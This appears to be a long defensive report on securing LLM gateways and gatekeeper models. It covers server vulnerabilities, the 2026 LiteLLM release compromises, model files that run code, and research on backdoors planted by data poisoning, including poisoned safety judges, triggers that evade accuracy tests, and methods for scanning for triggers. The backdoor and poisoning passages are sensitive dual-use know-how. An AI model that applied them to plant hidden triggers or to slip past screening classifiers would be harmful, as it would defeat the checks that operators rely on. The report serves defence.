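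When Oligo published its account in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system, was still vulnerable. In 2026, well over a year after Meta had fixed the original code, Orca Security reported three more deserialisation flaws in SGLang. Two let an attacker with no account run code on any server that exposed certain optional features to the network.

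Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, whose operators had exposed connections that only their own machines should reach. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor estimate of how many AI systems an attacker could have taken over.

### From disclosure to attack

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that an attacker used LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw about 36 hours after its disclosure. The attacker targeted database tables that hold credentials. Clark works for Sysdig, the security company that observed the activity.

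The 36 hours began when GitHub's global database listed the advisory. BerriAI had released the fixed version on 19 April, and SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* dates the maintainers' advisory to 20 April. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first attempt to 26 April. An organisation that watched LiteLLM's releases therefore had a week to upgrade, while one that relied on alerts from the global database had a day and a half. Sysdig can only report attacks on systems it monitors, so there may have been earlier ones.

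A published patch doesn't always lead to an immediate attack, but operators can't tell in advance which flaws will be attacked quickly. On 2 September 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the Starlette flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. According to Corgea, this was months after the original advisory. The listing doesn't show that anyone used the flaw against LiteLLM. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) recorded no known attacks on Triton two days after Nvidia published its fix, which is too early to be very reassuring. Obsidian had seen no attacks using the three LiteLLM flaws it described, even though the developers had merged a first, partial patch in public two months before the complete fix.

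In autumn 2026 LiteLLM announced that it would start distributing fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a Private Registry first, and publish the patch and advisory only after organisations had had time to upgrade. It explained that attackers can find a flaw by comparing the old and new code, and that AI agents make this comparison almost immediate. The April attack fits that concern but is weak evidence about the effect of agents, because a skilled person could probably have worked out the same flaw in 36 hours.

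Open-source users outside the private channel have to wait for fixes. They keep running a vulnerable gateway, and without an advisory they don't know to disconnect it from the internet or switch off the affected feature. Private fixes can also leak, and an attacker who obtains one can work out the vulnerability from it, as they could from a public fix, while these users still have no patch. LiteLLM says it will continue to release every security fix publicly, but users outside the channel remain exposed until it does.

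Developers commonly keep a flaw secret while they write the fix. Wiz reported the Triton flaws on 15 May 2025 and did not disclose them publicly until Nvidia's patch was ready on 4 August. LiteLLM's plan would keep a flaw secret even after some users have the fix. A delay of a few days, with the disclosure date fixed in advance, seems defensible for a flaw that lets strangers take over a gateway. A longer delay would mostly benefit those with access to the registry, and the developers should end any delay at once if attacks begin.

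### Hardening the servers

Many of LiteLLM's flaws mattered because ordinary users, or strangers, could reach its management functions. An organisation can move these functions to a separate administration interface that accepts connections only from a few internal machines. If the main interface no longer exposed them, this would have blocked the Host-header bypass and kept ordinary users away from the configuration. It would not have stopped the SQL injection or the redirection, because both used requests that the gateway has to accept from applications. Administrators also lose some convenience, particularly when fixing something from home.

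The interface still needs its own checks. The three flaws Obsidian described could be exploited because each part of LiteLLM relied on an earlier part to check the user's permission, so Obsidian recommends checking again at the function that performs the action. Administrators also need strong credentials. Operators frequently leave LiteLLM's master key at the example value printed in its documentation, according to Security Arsenal's account of research by Wiz. Anyone who tries that value then has full control, whatever version is running.

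To address the ZeroMQ flaws, each internal process should verify a sender's identity before accepting its messages, and sockets should listen only on the internal network. Authentication requires distributing and replacing more secrets, and it adds a little processing to each message. The receiving process should also use a message format that can't contain executable code, in case an attacker obtains one of those secrets.

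Turning off unused features takes less work. The SGLang flaws that Orca found affected only servers with particular features exposed, and LiteLLM's token-login flaw affected only organisations that had enabled it. Guardrails also added risk, as both the Python isolation flaw and the logging leak came from them. LiteLLM can also start other programs on its server to give agents access to tools. The Hacker News reports that attackers exploited a flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-42271, before mid-2026. Even without a flaw, a LiteLLM administrator can use the feature to run code, so Obsidian advises treating that role as full control of the machine. An organisation that uses the gateway only to forward requests to a model could do without token login, guardrails and tool access.

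Memory-safe parsers help with a narrower set of problems. A parser interprets incoming data, and in languages such as C++ a mistake in the parser can let a request overwrite memory beyond the space set aside for it. According to Nvidia's record, one of the Triton flaws was an error of this kind. Languages such as Rust normally prevent these errors, but they wouldn't have prevented Triton's failure to check who owned a memory region. LiteLLM is written mostly in Python, which already prevents most such errors, and its flaws were mistakes about permissions and trust. Rewriting a parser also takes much longer than adding a missing permission check, so it makes most sense for code that reads data from strangers.

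It is safer to list the fields that software may log than the fields it must remove, because a new field then stays out of the logs until someone decides that it is safe. Braintrust adopted this approach in its fix after its monitoring software recorded LiteLLM users' provider credentials. The drawback is that engineers will sometimes lack a detail they need to trace a fault. The same principle would have helped with redirection, where LiteLLM's checks missed some settings that could change the destination.

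Fast patching is the only one of these measures that removes a known flaw. After the April attack, a monthly maintenance window looks too slow for a gateway on the public internet. To upgrade within a day or two, an organisation needs a list of every copy it runs, including those inside other products, and a quick test that access decisions still work. If untrusted users could reach the flaw before the upgrade, the organisation also needs to replace the exposed keys and look for accounts or settings that an attacker may have added. Installing each new version the moment it appears is also risky, because attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM's official releases in March and October 2026.

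## How malicious code and model files get in through releases

When an organisation's staff install a malicious release, they put the attacker's code inside their gateway, so the attacker does not have to find the gateway or get past a firewall.

### From source code to a running server

Developers keep a program's source code in a shared repository, often on GitHub. An automated release pipeline fetches the code, combines it with packages written by other people, tests it and builds an installable file. The pipeline may also sign the file, so anyone with the matching public key can check that it hasn't changed since. It then uploads the file to a registry. PyPI is the main public registry for Python packages, and container registries hold Docker images, which bundle a program with the software it needs to run. Finally, the customer's machine downloads and installs the file.

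| Step | Who can alter the release | What happened to LiteLLM in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Developers who can approve changes; owners who can edit the approval rules | The official source code stayed clean both times |
| Build | Anyone who can edit the pipeline's instructions; every tool that runs in it | In March a tool in the pipeline probably leaked credentials; in October the attacker changed the instructions |
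| Signing | Anyone who has the key or can make the pipeline use it | In October the pipeline signed the malicious release |
| Registry | Anyone with a publishing credential; the registry's operators | In March the attacker uploaded packages directly |
| Installation | Whoever chooses the version | Systems set to take the newest version installed the malware |

The source code was clean in both attacks, so reading it would not have revealed them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) makes this point about the March attack and warns of the risk from published packages that don't match their source.

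### March: a security scanner in the pipeline

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Many developers run Trivy inside their pipelines, where it may be able to read their secrets. According to Trend Micro (2026), an intruder exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's pipeline in late February and took an access token. Aqua started replacing its credentials on 1 March but didn't replace them all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones.

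On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect nearly all the release tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. These tags identify the add-on's versions, so a project that requested an old, trusted version by its tag would get the attackers' code. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the group also published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner itself, version 0.69.4.

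LiteLLM's pipeline used the scanner Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that turned this into a serious problem. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a particular version, so it could pick up a bad one. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment. That environment also held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, as fixed values that didn't expire. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, which a scanner doesn't need.

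The attacker bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two packages straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaffer. Both versions hid malicious code in the gateway's server software, and 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs every time it starts. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

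Forty minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A company whose domain was linked had credentials to check and probably replace, though the link doesn't prove that the attacker entered its systems.

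How the attacker got the publishing token is less certain than LiteLLM's account suggests. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) attributes the theft to a Trivy scan in a GitHub workflow, whereas Dholakia and Jaff describe a pipeline on CircleCI, a different build service. BoostSecurity Labs (2026) checked a sample of the CircleCI logs and found that the pipeline had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. The sample may have missed the run that installed the compromised version, or the token may have leaked some other way. In either case, the fixed credentials were available to tools that did not need them.

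LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. It separated testing, scanning and publishing, began replacing fixed credentials with short-lived ones, and pinned the pipeline's tools. It also deleted about 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of the code), which an attacker might have used to run jobs in the pipeline. From version 1.83.0, it signed its Docker images. By October, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* (2026), releases ran through a private repository, and normally only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish them.

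### October: a key left active for 136 days

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security and Wang is one of its engineers. Their account replaced one LiteLLM published on the day of the attack, which suggested that the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability and found tokens in the gateway's logs. LiteLLM has kept the earlier version online with a warning that parts of it are wrong.

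The Vanguard USA (2026) gives the sequence from the later account:

1. On 27 May a configuration file for the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental service, went into a public repository. It contained the platform's master key. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token. The platform needed this token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the organisation's owner and gave full control of every LiteLLM repository.
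3. The attacker used this control to run pipeline jobs that sent out secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two engineers who could maintain the project.
4. On 21 October the attacker triggered a malicious release, version 1.107.0, with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Two simple measures could have interrupted this sequence. Revoking the key in May would have closed the route the attacker used, and a token limited to proposing changes would at least have made the next steps much harder. Aqua had made a similar mistake with Trivy when it did not fully replace its credentials, which left an intruder able to get back in.

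According to the build records that Help Net Security describes, the pipeline built the release from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. LiteLLM's first-day report, as IT-Administrator relays it, adds that the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on the code and install a modified workflow, then used a third account to delete the workflow's logs. LiteLLM later corrected this report, but these details don't depend on its mistaken explanation of how the attacker got the tokens.

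The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 UTC until about 13:20. The Docker images remained available until 14:20, including under general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so a system that followed those labels could install the malware without anyone choosing version 1.107.0. Wiz put PyPI downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA. The number of victims is probably much smaller, since one company's build machines may download the same package many times.

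Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) describes malware that stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. As in March, it used Python's startup files, so it could run even if an application never loaded LiteLLM. It also tried to copy the provider keys from the gateway's database. A second component repeatedly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to download. The file was empty when Socket's researchers looked, but the attacker could have added an address later.

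About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models the keys could reach. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the victim's accounts and permissions. This fits LiteLLM's conclusion, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* (2026), that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", meaning provider keys.

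These attackers wanted credentials, but they could also have changed a gatekeeper model's answers. An organisation that called its gatekeeper model through LiteLLM would need to replace its keys and review the access it had granted during the compromise.

### What a signature proves

*What we are changing after October 21* (LiteLLM, 2026) states that LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. A customer who checked the signature on the Docker image would therefore have found it valid. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the signing key signed those exact bytes, but it can't show whether an employee or an attacker controlled the pipeline.

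Signing was a suitable defence against the kind of attack LiteLLM had suffered in March. Dholakia and Jaff wanted to protect users if someone published a release with stolen registry credentials, altered a file in the registry, or moved a version label afterwards. A signature can expose all three, provided the attacker can't also use the signing key. That condition did not hold in October, when the attacker controlled the pipeline that signed the releases.

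PyPI's Trusted Publishing, another of the March reforms, had the same limit. It lets a project name the workflow that may upload its packages and gives that workflow a credential lasting a few minutes, so the project no longer has to store a permanent publishing token like the one the attacker took in March. But someone who can rewrite the approved workflow can still publish through it.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and in November began using keyless signing, in which the release workflow proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a short-lived certificate. A public log records the signing. The attacker would have no long-lived key to steal and could not erase the public entry by deleting the workflow's own logs. Keyless signing probably wouldn't have stopped the October release, however, because the hijacked workflow could have obtained a certificate under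 its real identity.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a record of which service built a file, from what source, and with which instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework maintained under the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how far a customer can rely on this record. Its first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing secret away from the build steps that developers write, which makes the record much harder to forge.

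After the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) planned to add SLSA provenance and hoped it would give users confidence that releases were "safe and from us". Provenance can help show that a release came from LiteLLM, but someone still has to examine the source code and build instructions to judge whether it is safe, because a trustworthy build service will build malicious code and record the build accurately.

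Provenance might have exposed the October release if customers' software had automatically compared the recorded source with BerriAI/litellm, since a person could easily miss the hyphen. But a provenance record usually names the repository that contains the workflow, and may omit other repositories the workflow fetches code from. LiteLLM ran its releases through a private repository, so a record that named only that repository could have looked normal. A customer's policy would also have to require the record to name the public repository and the exact version of its code.

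A stronger check is to compare the finished package with the official source. LiteLLM did this after March for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. The comparison would probably have caught the October package too, because the official source for 1.107.0 didn't contain the malware. It is fairly easy for plain Python files but harder for compiled code, where two untampered builds of the same source may differ. Developers can remove those differences with some work. The comparison is not much use unless someone outside the release pipeline runs it.

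### Two approvals, one theft

LiteLLM required one person to trigger a release and another to approve it. Until the week of the attack, the approval had to come from an account locked to a particular device. That week, the team let any two engineers trigger and approve releases. Tech Trenches quotes the reason as "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases", and IT-Administrator explains that LiteLLM wanted to send customers bug fixes every day.

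Requiring two people is useful against one careless or dishonest engineer. It gave little protection here because the leaked master key led to the owner's token, which led to the others. The attacker had to collect more tokens but didn't need a second way in. LiteLLM's later account shows that its controls were not independent, although on the first day it wrote that the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls".

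The device-locked account would have been a better second barrier, since a remote attacker can copy a token but not a laptop. Even that might have failed. If the owner's token could switch off protection for the code, it may also have been able to change the approval rule. The rule is much stronger if no single account can change it, including the owner's, and if the second approver has to confirm each release on a physical device. (How much a second approval adds in general depends on how likely both are to fail together, a calculation that belongs with the protection of signing keys.)

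Requiring a second person's approval can delay releases, especially when an urgent fix is ready and that person is asleep. LiteLLM loosened its approval rule for an ordinary business reason, and other projects will face the same pressure. On 2 November, the company announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term-support version, according to its list of posts (LiteLLM, 2026). If more customers can stay on one version and receive only necessary fixes, LiteLLM should have less reason to relax the rule again.

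### Pinning versions and waiting

Customers can't secure a supplier's pipeline, but they can choose when to accept its releases. They can do this by pinning each dependency, which means specifying the exact version to install. Dholakia and Jaffer's advice after the March incident was that people who had installed LiteLLM without pinning a version could have received the malware, as could people who had installed another package that depended on LiteLLM.

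A lockfile extends pinning to these indirect dependencies. It lists the exact version of every package and usually a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The installer rejects a file whose hash doesn't match. Portkey's *Moving Fast Has a Security Bill and It Just Came Due* credits this check with protecting teams during the attack it describes, and ranks a plain version number well below a lockfile. (Portkey sells a competing gateway.)

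For LiteLLM itself, the hashes probably mattered less than Portkey suggests. The malicious packages of March and October all had new version numbers, so specifying an older version would have kept them out. The lockfile helped mainly by also fixing the versions of indirect dependencies. Hashes become essential when an attacker changes what an existing label refers to, as TeamPCP did with Trivy. The same applies to Docker images, which an organisation can request by hash instead of by a movable label such as "latest".

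A supplier that pins its dependencies protects customers from only some attacks. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies and didn't fetch the malicious packages from PyPI. In October, the pipeline put the malware into the image itself, so the supplier's pinning didn't help, but customers who had pinned an earlier image were safe.

Waiting a short time before installing a new version makes updating safer. Portkey cites a proposal by the software developer Simon Willison for a "cooldown", in which an installer ignores new versions until they have been public for some time. A one-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since each lasted less than three hours. A week-long cooldown would have been risky in April, when attacks on LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw began seven days after the fix.

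So a fixed waiting period for every update seems unwise. A day is reasonable for a serious security fix on an exposed gateway, and a week or more for routine improvements. If attackers are already using the flaw, the organisation may have to upgrade at once, first taking the gateway off the public internet if it can. Waiting also depends on someone else detecting the malware in the meantime. Both LiteLLM packages behaved conspicuously enough to be noticed within hours, but malware that stayed inactive for a month could outlast most waiting periods.

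It therefore helps to run each new version first on a test gateway with no real credentials and restricted internet access. Engineers can look for unexpected connections and check that known requests still get the right decisions. This requires a second installation and some staff time, which is a small burden for a gateway that stores a whole company's keys.

### Model files that run code

A gatekeeper model also arrives as a release, usually a folder containing the weights and several smaller files. With some weight formats, loading the file can run code hidden in it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has traditionally saved models in one such format, pickle, which was also behind the messaging flaws in inference servers. The hidden code can take over the server before the model answers any requests.

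Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch's normal loading function accepts only weights and a short list of simple objects by default. This blocks ordinary malicious files, but the loader still has to interpret a complicated format safely. A flaw in earlier versions let code run even when the user had chosen this restricted mode. Scanners that search pickle files for suspicious instructions also help, though an attacker can try to disguise the instructions.

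Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file begins with the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program reading the file has nothing to execute, although a bug in the program could still be dangerous. Many developers already publish in this format, so operators give up little by using it for most models. An organisation that has only a pickle file can convert it on an isolated machine and then discard that machine.

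An attacker can still tamper with the weights in a safetensors file by changing the numbers directly or training in a backdoor. The smaller files that come with the weights also affect what the model does, and an operator who checks only the weights may miss changes to those files.

| File | Can it run code? | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle | Yes, when a program loads it without restrictions | Anything the loading program can reach |
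| Weights in safetensors | Not by design | The model's behaviour |
| Configuration | It can name Python code for the loader to run | The model's structure or the meaning of its outputs |
| Chat template | Yes, if the software doesn't isolate it | The text and instructions the model receives |
| Tokeniser | Not normally | How text becomes the numbers the model reads |

Some models need their own Python code, and the configuration tells the loader where to find it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". Operators often turn it on because a new model won't load otherwise. It is safer to build a gatekeeper on a model that doesn't need the option. If no such model is suitable, someone has to review the code and keep a fixed copy, since the online version may change.

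A configuration file can do harm even if it contains no code. Suppose a screening classifier produces output 0 for harmless text and output 1 for an attack. The configuration file often stores the names of these outputs. If someone swaps the names and the gateway relies on them, the gateway will admit attacks and refuse harmless requests, even though the model's weights are unchanged. A quick test would reveal the swap, but a changed threshold that affected only borderline requests would be harder to notice.

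A chat template is a small program that arranges instructions and messages into the text given to a language model. In 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, allowed a malicious template to run code on the host machine. Isolating the template prevents that, but an isolated template can still omit part of a request or add an instruction to approve it. So operators need to review changes to templates as they would changes to the access rules. Templates, unlike weights, are short enough for a person to read.

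### Signing a model

OpenSSF's model-signing project extends signatures from single files to whole models. Its software computes a hash for each file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The operator later recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The check fails if anyone has replaced the weights or configuration, or removed a file. The signer can use a stored key or the keyless method that LiteLLM adopted.

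Signing all the files in the model folder together prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with an altered template. The signature proves who signed the files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't show what data the model was trained on or how it behaves, so a correctly signed model can contain a backdoor. Signing also doesn't help if an attacker controls the pipeline that signs the model, a problem LiteLLM's customers had with ordinary software.

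SLSA provenance can record which build or conversion process produced a model file and, if the developer includes them, which training code and data went into the model. Training records are often incomplete because a large model may pass through several organisations and many rounds of training. Even with a complete record, an operator would know where to look for a problem but couldn't rule one out.

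An organisation can add its own signature to the developer's. It first checks the developer's signature and tests the model with the exact configuration and template it plans to use, then signs the whole folder with a key that the developer's pipeline can't access. This second signature records the organisation's approval as well as the file's origin. The inference server loads only folders that have it, so a developer's new release can't reach the gatekeeper until someone has tested it.

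The server should make this check each time it loads the model, since someone could alter the files after download. Computing the hashes of a very large model may add minutes to a restart, and a missing or expired certificate could keep the gatekeeper offline. Operators can reduce that risk by keeping the last approved model, with its signature, on the same site. They still have to protect the software that makes the check, because an attacker who can replace that software can remove the check.

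## Backdoors planted through training data and updates

A correctly signed model may still obey an attacker who influenced its training before anyone signed the file. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a model that detects network intrusions. By slipping examples into its training data, which researchers call poisoning, an attacker could teach it to ignore any traffic that carries a hidden mark. (Their report closes a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.)

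### A definition

Let x be an access request, including everything the gatekeeper model sees about it, and let c(x) be the correct decision. Let t(x) be the same request with the attacker's trigger added, and let a be the decision the attacker wants, usually "allow". A backdoored gatekeeper G then behaves as follows:

- G(x) = c(x) for ordinary requests
- G(t(x)) = a for triggered requests

This adapts the definition for text classifiers in *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Real models fit the definition only approximately, so researchers measure two rates. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and attack success is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's answer. An attacker wants high attack success without a noticeable fall in clean accuracy.

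Zhang and colleagues tested a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical writing style and a grammatical pattern as backdoor triggers, and each succeeded on at least 70% of triggered inputs. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can also be a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or fine-tuning itself (training the model further for a particular task). An organisation that tests a downloaded model only before fine-tuning it would miss a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning.

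### How an attacker reaches the training data

Whoever publishes a base model controls all of its training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor introduced during its initial training. Nine Latin tokens (words or pieces of words) make it switch from English to French. In the model's middle layers, the signal for this switch stays separate from the normal representation of language, so checking those layers for signs of French would not detect the switch.

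Purchased or scraped data gives an attacker less control. Published datasets often list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so an attacker can buy an expired address and put new text there. *SilentCall* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that success depended on the number of documents, not their share of the data. That backdoor only disrupted the model's output, which is probably easier than training it to make a plausible wrong decision. Even so, limiting each supplier to 1% of the data offers less protection than it seems to, because one supplier could still contribute 10,000 documents to a collection of a million.

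Training on user feedback lets an attacker choose the label as well as the text. In an access system, an attacker could send requests containing the trigger and then report each refusal as a mistake. If the organisation trains on those reports without checking them, the model learns to approve requests that contain the trigger.

Attackers can also plant backdoors through rapid updates. Some organisations retrain a screening classifier whenever someone reports a new way past it, training it on variations of the reported attack written by a language model. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data made such a classifier let through 87% of harmful queries that contained the backdoor's trigger.

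### Poisoned judges

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models that judge text, including one that labels prompts as safe or toxic. With 10% of its training data poisoned, this model labelled toxic prompts as safe 89% of the time according to the paper's summary, or 82.9% according to its detailed results. The rate was already 45.0% before the poisoning, perhaps partly because it counts every answer the attacker would want, whatever caused it. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 92.7% both before and after, so an accuracy test would have shown no change.

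They also poisoned a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, again with 10% of the training data, and varied how much the attacker controlled. The percentages show how often the attacker's answers got the top score on 80 test questions.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker chooses | Rare word | Writing style | Grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes web pages | Text | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
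| Labels data | Text and labels | 25% | 85% | 10% |
| Controls the training | Text, labels and which examples to poison | 93.8% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

Before the poisoning, these rates were between 0% and 14%. An attacker who could only publish web pages almost never got the top score, but the rare word raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3, which could be enough for approval if the organisation sets a low threshold. An attacker with full control could poison 1% of the training data instead of 10%, and the rare word still earned the top score 81.2% of the time.

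The attacker in these experiments also controlled the model that wrote the answers and trained it to include the trigger every time. Assuming this much control is generous to the attacker in a contest between language models, but it is realistic for access requests, because the requester usually writes at least part of the request.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

If engineers test a gatekeeper on a million requests and it decides all of them correctly, they can say with 95% confidence that it makes no more than about three errors per million requests, provided that future requests resemble the ones they tested. A model with a true error rate of p on such requests has a (1 − p)^1,000,000 chance of making no errors in the test, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.000003.

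Random test requests can easily miss a backdoor's trigger, while an attacker who knows the trigger can use it in the first request. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible sequences, so a million random ones have a one-in-a-billion chance of including the trigger. If testers instead send a million requests of a thousand random tokens each, the trigger could occur in about a thousand places in each request, and the chance rises to about one in a million.

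In practice, many backdoors are easier to set off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. If any one of the three tokens were enough, a million tests with one random token each would set off the backdoor about 30 times. Li, Han and colleagues found in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) that substitute words could also activate backdoors. The trigger's position made little difference in most of their tests, though moving one trigger from the start of the prompt to the end cut its success rate from 66% to 18%.

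Triggers made of ordinary words also go off by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers fired on about 1% of 5,000 general queries, and triggers of four or five words on about 0.1%. Ordinary testing could catch such a backdoor, but only if someone investigates the individual failures rather than dismissing them as the model's usual errors.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

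Better tests can't always find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The model is accurate when the bank tests it on applications it has kept back. But the company can secretly tell customers how to alter a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan.

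Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about such backdoors, under different assumptions. The broader one covers any classifier but assumes that the bank can only send inputs and read the answers, not inspect the weights. The attacker adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input's small details, and the model changes its answer when it finds one. If nobody can forge the signatures, nobody without the attacker's key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. They also show that the backdoor can survive the usual method of adjusting weights, so further training may not remove it.

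Their other result holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data, but they prove it only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. Both start from randomly chosen numbers. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data but replaces these numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the replacements from truly random numbers would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Other researchers have since extended results of this kind to some image networks, but they have not shown that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable.

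All these constructions assume that the attacker sets the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only label training examples, and reaches a conclusion more hopeful for defenders. Let V be the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger, with V(x) = 1 if x contains one. The attacker uses V to label a set of examples S, and training on S produces a model whose backdoor fires when V(x) = 1. The training procedure has therefore learned V from S. If the backdoor makes errors on at most a fraction ε of triggered inputs and of ordinary ones, a defender who repeats the training on a similar set of examples gets a copy of V that is about as accurate.

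So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant by this method. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

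The defender needs as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used, and an organisation usually has none before an attack. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned text to the secret rule or write directly into the weights. It is therefore most reassuring to an organisation that trains its own gatekeeper and worries about the labels in its data, and offers little reassurance to one that downloads finished weights.

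### Searching for the trigger

A search may find a trigger that random tests would miss. Microsoft's scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. It prompts a model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which can make the model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples. It then ranks phrases from those fragments by three signs: whether the model attends to the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, whether the phrase makes the output unusually predictable, and whether partial versions have the same effect.

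In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) treats the scanner as the standard to beat and reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoors with no false alarms. All 41 models had learned to give one fixed response. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a more varied task, writing insecure code.

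A gatekeeper that answers only "allow" or "block" gives the kind of fixed response that suits this scanner. But its answers to ordinary requests are equally predictable, so one of the three signs may be weaker. Triggers based on a topic are a harder case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series, and only one was related to it. This tested only the idea that a model will leak its trigger, not the whole scanner. Microsoft's scanner also needs the model's weights, so an organisation that uses its gatekeeper through a provider's API would have to ask the provider to run the search.

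Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted base model, without running the suspect model, and measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. It then compares that score with the scores from a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. On two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. With an adjustment for how much each model had changed, the method raised no false alarms on six clean models. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to keep this score low, it found neither of the two triggers it looked for, and the backdoors still worked every time.

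Reese and colleagues found that trigger searches were arguably the most successful approach in the IARPA programme, especially as models grew. Methods that only examined weights were faster but became much less reliable on large models. The researchers also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that a model learns from its data and that an attacker could exploit. A scanner may therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted. The weakness is still a good reason to keep the model away from access decisions until someone has fixed it.

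### Repairing a model

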